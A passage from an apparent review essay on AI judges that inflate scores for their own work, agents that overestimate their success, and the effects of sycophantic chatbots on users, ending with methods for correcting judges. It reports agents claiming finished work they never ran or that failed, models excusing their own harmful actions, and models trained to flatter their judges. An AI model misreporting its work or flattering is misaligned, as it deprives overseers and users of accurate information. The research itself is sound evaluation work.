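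Most of the inflation was on faulty patches. The scale's maximum may explain part of this, since it limits how much the scores of correct patches can rise. Either way, the judge is less useful because the scores of faulty patches move closer to those of correct ones.

Other tests produced larger errors. In one, researchers planted code comments that led models to write insecure patches. Judges were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was in their own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

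When a different model wrote the patch, placing it in the judge's own turn had little effect on the correctness ratings, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore miss the problem. But position alone did shift ratings in prewritten scenarios about phishing emails and other computer risks, so the effect doesn't always require text the judge wrote.

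### Why a label mattered in one study and not the other

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, explicit authorship statements had a weak effect, typically within half a point out of ten, whereas Chae and colleagues found that a label shifted scores for almost every judge. Much of this apparent conflict is about what counts as a large effect. Chae and colleagues' gap of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 covers 7 percent of the range, or about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Their gap for research proposals was only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, within the variation that *Self-Attribution Bias* treated as minor.

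The tasks also differed in how subjective they were. A judge can point to the line that makes a patch insecure, but it can't settle whether a set of story ideas is original in the same way. Within Chae and colleagues' results, the label had its largest effects on two of the vaguer criteria. This fits the idea that a judge relies more on the label when the work offers less evidence, but that idea doesn't explain why position had a strong effect on code, where a correct answer exists.

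Position may be a more convincing sign of authorship than a user's claim, because users can write "you made this" about anything, whereas a message in the model's own turn is normally its own. The text may then confirm or contradict that impression. Another model's patch may still look unfamiliar in the judge's turn, while a list of prewritten story constraints gives the judge almost nothing to recognise, so it has no reason to doubt the attribution. This would explain why the true source mattered for patches but not for story ideas, and recognition would still play a role. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. An experiment could show the judge its own and another model's work, with true and false labels, in its own turn and the user's, testing every combination on both a checkable task and a subjective one.

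Chae and colleagues didn't vary position, and *Self-Attribution Bias* tested explicit statements only on insecure patches. Until someone tests both cues on the same work, the safest reading is that either can inflate a self-rating, that position has produced the larger errors, and that the effect of an explicit statement depends on the task.

### Checklists and related models

A detailed checklist should leave a judge less room for favour than a single overall score. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve judges that gave a yes or no for each criterion. They used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a reply contained no commas or whether code passed a particular test. For each judge, they calculated

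$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{judge passes it} \mid \text{the judge's own work fails})}{P(\text{judge passes it} \mid \text{an unrelated model's work fails})}$$

A judge that is equally lenient to its own work and to others' has a ratio of 1. When checking whether work followed instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically clear. On code, most ratios were clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, GPT-oss 120B's was 6.0 and GPT-5's was 20.2.

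GPT-5 has a large ratio even though 97 percent of its verdicts on code were correct. A very accurate judge can have a large ratio because it makes few errors about other models. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 0.5 percent of other models' failures and 10 percent of its own has a ratio of 20.

A strong programmer's remaining errors may be hard for anyone to spot, which could also explain a high ratio. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was above 1 in every group. GPT-oss 120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is not clear evidence of self-preference.

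Roytburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that difficulty explained most self-preference, but the two studies measure difficulty differently. Pombal and colleagues control for difficulty that judges share. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the code, it may misread it again when judging, even though the other eleven judges find the fault easily. Roytburg and colleagues' control covers that case because it uses the same judge's votes on other wrong answers to the same problem. Some of GPT-5's remaining ratio could therefore come from blind spots rather than favouritism.

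Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a test of medical conversations whose criteria include matters of opinion such as tone. HealthBench has no answer key for these, so they used the majority verdict of five large models as the baseline and subtracted each judge's average leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. Llama 4 Maverick's self-preference was close to zero, and Gemma 3 12B gave itself 2.1 points too few. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

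Judges can also favour other models from their own family. Pombal and colleagues found this even with checkable criteria, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues had earlier found it in ordinary scores. Models from one developer often share training data, so they may have similar styles and make similar mistakes.

A judge can overrate a model from its own family for reasons other than family bias. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 27B overrated Gemma 3 4B by 4.4 points, but Qwen3 30B, which is from a different family, overrated it by 4.9. Family bias seems a more likely explanation for how Gemma 3 4B scored Gemma 3 12B. It overrated that model by 8.5 points, while no judge from another family overrated it by more than 0.7.

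A checklist also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) used five criteria to assess feedback on students' explanations of code. A language model rated its own feedback higher than three human experts did. They call this self-preference, but it could equally be leniency towards all feedback. Some of the credit seems deserved, since the experts also preferred the model's feedback to the average teaching assistant's.

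### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Agents also rate themselves when they estimate how likely they are to complete a job. These ratings are easier to check because a researcher can compare the average estimated probability with the share of jobs that succeed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each paying $1 if the model solved the task and costing it $1 if it failed. They chose tasks so that the model had a 50 percent chance of solving each one. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that declined exactly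 those it would fail would average 50 cents per contract offered.

All the models still put their chances of success above 50 percent at the ninth contract, after seeing the results of the jobs they had accepted. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more, mainly because they became more cautious rather than much better at picking the right tasks. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimates, so the losses came from overestimating their chances.

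Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured the gap on 100 harder software jobs. They asked each model for the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed, first from the task alone and then after reading the finished patch:

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before the work | Estimate after reading the patch | AUROC after reading the patch |
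|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.51 |

Reading the patch didn't help the models tell which jobs had succeeded. Their AUROCs were close to chance, even though each estimate came from a new agent that hadn't written the patch. *Self-Attribution Bias* found an AUROC of 0.99 in new conversations, so its result doesn't hold for all code. One difference is that its patches came from a single attempt, while these came from agents that had worked through many steps, and an agent's failed patch may look much more plausible.

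Self-preference can't explain these overestimates by itself. In a small test of 25 jobs, GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own patches an average 74 percent chance of being correct and Gemini's 51 percent. Gemini gave its own 72 percent and GPT's 91 percent. Both models overestimated both sets of patches, and both rated GPT's patches higher, which were more often correct in the full set of jobs. Most of the excess therefore seems to come from leniency towards plausible code, regardless of which model wrote it.

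Estimates can also become too pessimistic. Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate its chance of success as it worked. Its estimates fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27 percent. They were almost as low for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked through a different set of software tasks. The models, tasks and prompts all differed between the studies, so it isn't clear which of these reversed the trend.

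### Agents' reports of finished work

Agents often report that a job is done when it has failed, and they usually don't present these reports as uncertain, as they would a forecast. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families, with an automatic check of whether each task had succeeded. The agent's last message claimed success in 45 percent of the failed airline tasks and 47 percent of the failed retail tasks, but only 3 percent of the failed telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed them before the conversation ended.

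These are shares of failed jobs, not of all jobs. The retail agents succeeded in 78 percent of their conversations and falsely claimed success in about another 10 percent. If they also reported every real success, their stated success rate would be about 88 percent, which is about 10 points too high.

In a second set of tasks, on apps for email, payments and shopping, agents recorded either success or failure in a database. Agents recorded success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs that had a record. This figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything, so it measures how often agents misreport a failure when they report at all. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

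An agent that doesn't know its job failed can write a false report without favouring its own work. Outside judges also struggled with these conversations. Advani tried five judges with several prompts, and none achieved an AUROC above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, even with the full task specification. Confident wording misled them. To measure self-preference, a researcher would have the agent report on its work twice, once with the transcript attributing the work to the agent and once with it attributing the work to someone else.

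Similar errors appear in real software work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from developers' sessions with coding agents against the record of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 percent). One wrong detail in an otherwise accurate report was enough to count, so this figure is not the share of jobs that failed.

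Yang and colleagues classified the errors in a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69 percent. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each began with a comment. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) also describes a developer who asked an agent to check every part of a feature and confirm that it worked. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete, and the developer replied with an error about a missing database column.

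*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, found that the records contradicted nine of the agents' reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. This suggests more than carelessness, which would sometimes lead an agent to report failure when its work was fine. In one of the false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output on both test cases, but it had never run that version.

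## What inflated ratings do to the people and systems that use them

An inflated rating does harm only when a person or a system acts on it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how people respond to flattering advice. Each of 1,510 American adults made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to give a stranger, how much to invest in stocks and how much tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chat, after a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

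Both chatbots favoured the participant's side. If people had taken this at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. The table gives the gap between the two groups' final decisions, in standard deviations of the decisions people made without a chat:

| Before deciding | Share of the chatbot's points that supported the participant's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
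|---|---|---|
| No chat | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More flattering chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The more flattering one made no significant difference compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers to predict the ordinary chatbot's effect, and 82 percent of them expected the gap to widen. The effect didn't differ significantly between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with and without a right answer. When there was a right answer, participants made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

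Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that slanted advice still contains facts and counterarguments, and that people who expect flattery allow for it. In line with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly. But the more flattering chatbot provided almost none of the ordinary one's benefit. So a flattering adviser can be worse than a franker one even if it is no worse than having none. Most other experiments compare a flattering adviser only with a franker one, which is one reason their results look more alarming.

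### More confidence without more knowledge

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. GPT-5.1 then showed them further sequences that followed the rule, and they could revise their guess after each one. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences:

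| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The effect didn't require flattering language. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking, 11.8 percent of them ended up with the right rule, which was no worse than with the uninstructed chatbot.

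Even a perfectly rational person can be misled this way. Suppose a participant thinks that "any even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two" are equally likely, and that one random even sequence in twenty goes up by two. The chatbot shows her 8-10-12. If she assumes that it picked a random example of the true rule, this sequence is twenty times as likely under the narrower rule, and her confidence in that rule should rise from 50 to 95 percent. But if the chatbot picked the sequence to match her guess, it would have done so under either rule, so she has learned nothing. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that someone who mistakes such examples for independent evidence becomes surer of her first guess, while the average belief across many such people doesn't move towards the truth.

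Something similar could happen to an author who shows successive drafts to a judge that tends to flatter her, because each high mark would look like new evidence. However, the number game was abstract and took about five minutes.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic task by asking 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with an agreeable chatbot and one with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions. On average, students achieved 49 percent of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5 percent with the agreeable one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. They followed both chatbots' advice about equally often, but the agreeable one's was more often useless.

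Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. One student who did worse with the agreeable chatbot attributed this to asking it uninformed questions. The study probably overstates what a developer would gain just by removing flattery, because both chatbots received a list of the student's misconceptions from a model that had seen the solutions. The corrective chatbot therefore knew more than an ordinary chatbot would.

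### Quarrels and apologies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on flattering verdicts about people's conduct, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the narrator in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the narrator's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

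Participants who discussed their own conflict with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for being right and 1.0 to 1.5 for repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

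Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person significantly changed these judgments. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

### Who trusts a frank adviser?

Participants in those experiments rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and were about 13 percent more willing to come back. This suggests that users reward flattery, but in two other studies more flattery did not raise ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. They trusted the version told to put accuracy before agreement less than the ordinary version (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5), but the two versions told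 to flatter scored no better than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points out of 5.

These results fit together if users dislike contradiction but don't want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already give. A developer guided by user ratings would then have little reason to make its models more or less flattering. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed curt, and the study didn't control for tone separately from agreement.

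### Writers and students

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also tested feedback on people's own work. Each of 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, got feedback at least twice from one of the four versions of the model, and revised the drafts. People who used the accuracy-first version added 14.7 words on average, and those who used the mildly flattering version added 6.7. The other two groups added about 9. An AI judge that wasn't told which version had given the feedback then marked the emails from 0 to 5. Marks rose in all four groups, by 0.30 points on average, and the final marks didn't differ significantly between groups.

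So flattery may lead people to revise less without making the result noticeably worse, at least for a short email. Each group's estimate was uncertain by about 0.15 points either way, half the average improvement, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The AI judge may also have missed differences that a human reader would notice.

There is much more opinion than data on how inflated marks affect students. In the comment piece *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) worries that AI feedback deprives students of their instructors' expertise, but he doesn't measure the effect of a generous mark. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a writing tool whose designers tied praise to specific achievements to avoid flattery. The people who tried it liked the encouraging tone, but that doesn't show whether more generous praise would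 have made their writing worse.

One trial shows that AI feedback can help students when people check it. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), 354 students got feedback from teaching assistants, some of whom could adopt or edit an AI's suggestions. The AI-assisted feedback led to better revisions. The trial didn't vary how generous the feedback was, so it can't show what effect inflated feedback has.

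The evidence on more serious harm is also indirect. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, suggests that repeated affirmation may make founders overconfident and lead them to make decisions too early. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages. Logs like these can't show whether the praise caused the delusions, worsened them or responded to them.

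### A weak agent passes a quality gate

Automated systems often have no way to discount a generous score. One example is a quality gate, a rule that lets work through when its score reaches a set level. Suppose a developer admits any agent whose work a judge accepts at least 80 percent of the time. An agent that is right only 30 percent of the time would pass with the typical judge of programming feedback in Jain and colleagues' study, which would accept 81 percent of its work. If the judge were GPT-4o, reviewing HumanEval code with the simplest prompt, even an agent that is right 95 percent of the time would fail, because GPT-4o would accept only 70 percent of its work. These are calculations from measured error rates, not observations of a real gate.

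Peer review provides more direct measurements. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o review 540 papers submitted to the 2025 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7 out of 10, whatever its quality. Among papers with little sign of AI writing, its scores averaged 1.6 points above the human reviewers' scores overall, but only 0.7 points above for accepted papers. The weakest papers therefore gained most, and a threshold of 6 would have let nearly every paper through.

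Other models show a similar pattern to different degrees. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that most of the open-weight models it tested scored papers 3 to 5 points above human reviewers, with the largest errors on weaker papers. Newer commercial models seem to do better. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which used 300 submissions to the 2026 edition, Gemini gave generous scores even to some rejected papers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to the human reviewers on rejected papers, but scored the best papers lower than the reviewers did.

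*Review Arcade* (2026) points out that conferences don't usually decide by a simple cutoff. Senior reviewers also weigh the reasons behind unusual scores and the competition for places. Sharma, Joachims and Dean gave GPT-4o this senior role, with all the human reviews for 230 papers. It accepted 19.1 percent of the papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5 percent. A judge that scores generously can therefore still be strict when deciding which papers to accept, so a developer needs to test it in the role it will have.

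Human reviewers who used AI were also less lenient than GPT-4o alone. On papers that received reviews written with and without AI, the AI-assisted reviews averaged about a quarter of a point higher. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points for the weakest papers and close to zero for good ones. This probably limits the damage, because the papers that gained most were the furthest from being accepted.

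### A developer picks the wrong version

A developer choosing between two versions of an agent only needs to know which is better. But a judge that accepts most bad work compresses the difference between their scores so much that chance can easily reverse the ranking.

Suppose one version is right 70 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and the developer tests each on its own set of 100 tasks. If she knows the right answers, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, and the worse version will come out ahead about 7 percent of the time. With the typical judge from Jain and colleagues' study, the expected acceptance rates are 89.7 and 87.6 percent. The expected difference is now only 2.1 points, with a standard error of 4.5, and the probability that the worse version wins is

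$$\Phi\left(-\frac{2.1}{4.5}\right) \approx 32\%$$

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. To get back to a 7 percent risk, she would need about 1,000 tasks per version instead of 100.

This route is an inference from how judges compress scores, and the 32 percent is not a count of real mistakes. Results from peer review suggest that AI judges can miss most of the difference between stronger and weaker work in practice. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, compared reviews of accepted and rejected papers on measures such as how many critical flaws they identified. Human reviews of the two groups differed on several measures. Of five automated systems, only one showed a significant difference, and on only one measure. Some of the difference in the human reviews is to be expected, because those reviews had influenced which papers were accepted.

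### A model learns what pleases its judge

When a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, the model learns to produce whatever scores well. In one common method, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the judge's score is the quality q plus a constant c and a bonus f for features it likes, the training signal for reply i is

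$$s_i - \bar{s} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (f_i - \bar{f})$$

Subtracting the average score cancels any constant the judge adds to every reply, so general leniency doesn't affect what the model learns, but a bonus given only to some replies does. Suppose a plain reply deserves a 7 and a flattering one a 6, and the judge adds 2 points to both and another 1.5 for flattery. The scores are then 9 and 9.5. The plain reply is 0.25 points below average and the flattering one 0.25 above, so the model learns to flatter even though the plain reply was better.

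In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, saying it had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

The evidence here covers only some of the steps by which a model might learn to please an AI judge. In one of Papadatos and Freedman's two tests, using a reward model's score to choose among many comments made feedback more biased towards users' tastes. *Review Arcade* describes work in which prompting a model once to improve a paper in light of AI reviews substantially raised the paper's scores, though some of those papers may really have improved. To show that a model has learned to please its judge, a researcher would need to find that its scores keep rising while an independent measure of quality stays flat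 or falls.

### When inflation is harmless

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. If an employer asks a judge to rank twenty job applications and the judge overrates them all by one point, the same applicant still comes first. Uneven inflation also preserves the order if better work always gets a higher score and the scores contain no noise. In practice scores do contain noise, so inflation that narrows the gaps between them still causes ranking mistakes.

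Inflation affects the ranking when it depends on who did the work. If the judge adds the extra point only to applications in its own style, it can put a weaker applicant first. But a difference in average inflation between two groups doesn't by itself show favour. Sharma, Joachims and Dean found that AI-assisted reviews were 0.38 points more generous to AI-assisted papers than to others. When they compared reviews of the same paper, the difference fell to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically clear. AI-assisted papers were more often weak, and AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general.

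*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. In a check on 15 pairs, human annotators preferred the human-written paper in 56.7 percent of their judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3 percent. However, the researchers had picked the pairs in which the AI reviewers favoured the AI-written paper most, so the check probably exaggerates how much human annotators and AI reviewers usually disagree.

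When the pass mark is fixed, even adding the same bonus to every score changes how many essays pass. Suppose the true marks of a large group of essays follow a normal distribution with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 7. About 16 percent of the essays deserve to pass. If a judge adds one point to every essay, 50 percent will pass, although the ranking does not change.

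The bonus also misleads anyone who reads a score as an absolute measure. A student deciding whether her draft is finished sees only her own mark, not a ranking. If she gets an 8, she may think her essay is unusually good, while a teacher who has seen a hundred marks from the same judge may know that it gives most essays an 8.

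## Correcting an inflated judge

A remedy for inflated scores has to fit the cause, and some remedies introduce errors of their own. Hiding authors' names won't correct a judge that adds a point to every essay, because strangers get the extra point too. Subtracting a point from every score would correct it, but if the judge adds the point only for its user, strangers' scores will end up too low.

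### Hiding the author and starting afresh

Blind evaluation counters favouritism based on labels. The developer removes names and remarks such as "I wrote this", and shuffles the answers so that none gains from its position. Margalit and colleagues tested both precautions on their twelve models. Showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The model that always came first in the fixed order scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was shuffled. No other model held the first slot in the fixed order, so the figure may not apply to others.

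Removing the author's name from an answer leaves its style, which a judge may still recognise. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced a few words with synonyms before a judge chose between two answers, and the judges favoured their own answers less. But when they went further towards removing all stylistic differences, self-preference rose again. They suggest that models can recognise their own work at several levels of meaning. Another possible reason is that rewording leaves the reasoning intact, so a judge that made a mistake when answering may still find it convincing. In essays, wording is part of what the judge marks, so even swapping synonyms could change the score the work deserves.

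Judges can also penalise kinds of work that models rarely produce. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), AI judges accepted only 88 percent of human-written comments on student writing as accurate and helpful. Some of the 448 rejected comments were poor, but others were brief corrections such as "comma after to", or friendly personal praise. Because the judges had seen only an excerpt, they also rejected some correct comments about problems visible only in the full essay. Showing them the whole essay might have prevented some of these rejections, but hiding the commenter's name would not have prevented any.

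Starting a new conversation removes another cue, the judge's record of having done the work or talked to its author. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that this made judges better at telling correct patches from faulty ones. Li and colleagues' results support doing the same for users, since the models they tested criticised conduct more readily when it seemed to be a stranger's. An app could send a user's essay to the model in a new conversation, present it as a third party's work, and show the user the mark unedited. If the original chatbot rewrote the verdict in its own reply, it might soften the criticism again. A new conversation would not remove general leniency, since Kaddour and colleagues' agents overrated finished patches even when they had not written them.

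### Deciding before the discussion

The simplest protection against scoring deference is to record the judge's score before the author or another rater comments on it, because a judge can't defer to a claim it hasn't seen. If the author then objects, the developer can put the first assessment and the objection side by side in a new prompt. On average, the models Kim and Khashabi tested were less easily swayed in that format than when a user raised the objection in a reply.

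A judge that ignored every objection would keep all its mistakes. But if it corrects a share c of its wrong verdicts after an objection and gives up a share w of its right ones, objections improve its accuracy only when its initial accuracy g is low enough:

$$g < \frac{c}{c+w}$$

With Kim and Khashabi's rates for detailed arguments (c = 66.4 percent, w = 45.2 percent), the break-even point is about 60 percent.

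How much room a judge has to reason also affects these rates. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model can't finish its reasoning, caving in and correcting itself act as a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing either suppresses both. With enough room, the two become distinct and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A judge that has to answer an objection with only a number may therefore be at a disadvantage.

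Rubrics can make a judge defer less to the author's opinion by giving it something else to rely on. *iRULER* (2026) describes a writing tool that scores a text on each criterion separately, explains each score using the rubric's description of that level, and combines the scores into a mark out of 100. The tool in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* applies a similar idea to comments, and its praise was more specific than the praise produced by a generic request for positive feedback. Specific reasons make a generous mark easier to challenge but don't guarantee its accuracy. Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference when judges only had to say whether work met a checkable criterion.

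### Letting a minority reject

Jain and colleagues proposed a minority veto for judges that accept almost everything. Each of their fourteen judges labels a piece of programming feedback valid or invalid. A program then marks the feedback invalid if at least four judges labeled it invalid, and valid otherwise.

The veto works because these judges rarely reject good feedback, so even a few rejections are meaningful. Jain and colleagues compared each method's estimate of how much of a producer's feedback was valid with the human experts' figure:

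| Method | Largest error for any of six producers |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, repaired data | 2.8 |

The repairs were needed because 9.7 percent of the judges' verdicts were missing or didn't match the feedback they were meant to assess. The majority rule required eight "valid" votes, and a missing verdict couldn't count as one. The repairs barely changed the veto's results.

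The veto accepted 95.5 percent of valid feedback. It rejected more of the invalid feedback than the majority vote did, but still accepted more than two thirds of it. Its estimates were accurate partly because so little of the feedback was bad. When 92.5 percent of the work is valid, the veto's two types of error nearly cancel out, and its estimate is about 93.5 percent. For a producer that is right half the time, the same error rates would give an estimate of 82 percent. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to choose four as the threshold, so another task may need a different one.

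### What a larger panel can't remove

A panel can dilute one judge's favouritism. If one of twenty judges adds 2 points to its own work, the panel's average rises by only 0.1. *Language Model Council* (2024) reports that a panel of twenty models reduced self-preference in this way. When researchers measure a judge's bias by comparing its scores with a panel's, they should leave that judge out of the panel. Wang and colleagues show that including it hides a fifth of the bias when there are five judges.

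An error that all the judges share stays in the average. If each judge's score is the true quality q plus a shared error b and an individual error u, then the average of k judges is

$$\bar{s} = q + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j$$

Adding judges shrinks the last term but doesn't change b. If fourteen judges each independently caught 20 percent of the invalid feedback, about 4 percent would get past all of them, but in Jain and colleagues' data 26 percent did.

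Choosing judges from different developers may not be enough. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated 2,500 samples of the models' replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. No judge rated a model from its own developer. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the correlation with the judges' ratings.

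So AI judges and the models they rate may share an idea of a good assistant that people don't hold. A developer who used the panel to check a model's account of itself would find support that the human ratings don't provide. The evidence is thin, because the pattern appeared on only one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.042 and no correction for multiple tests. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive, and the judges and people also agreed fairly well on that trait (0.59).

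### Working back from a known error rate

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, she can calculate the true share of good work, g, from the share the judge accepts, a. Collecting the terms that contain g in Jain and colleagues' formula for a gives

$$a = (1-\mathrm{TNR}) + g\,(\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1)$$

and therefore

$$g = \frac{a+\mathrm{TNR}-1}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1}$$

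Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

The typical judge of programming feedback has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, so an observed rate of 85.5 percent becomes (0.855 + 0.25 − 1)/(0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.105/0.21, or 50 percent. The correction removes 35.5 points of inflation, but dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the observed rate by nearly five. If the developer tested 100 pieces of work, the observed rate would be uncertain by about 7 points either way, and the corrected rate by about 33.

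That assumes she knows the judge's error rates exactly. If the TNR were 0.20, the corrected figure would be 34 percent, and if it were 0.30, it would be 60 percent. She could measure the error rates more precisely by having people label more work, but then she could use those labels to estimate quality directly. If people label a random sample of 200 pieces and half are good, the labels alone give the share of good work to within about 7 points. If she instead uses 100 good and 100 bad pieces to measure this judge's error rates, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 22 points, even if the judge then scores an unlimited amount of work. The variance is about ten times as large, so she would get a better estimate without the judge.

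Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. If half the work is good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, it has to be right about 85 percent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction magnifies error only slightly when a judge makes few mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its TPR was 0.871 and its TNR 0.968, so each point of error in the observed rate becomes only 1.2 points after correction. The paper applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and states its main assumption, that the judge's accuracy is the same throughout.

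### Calibrating on the right people and the right task

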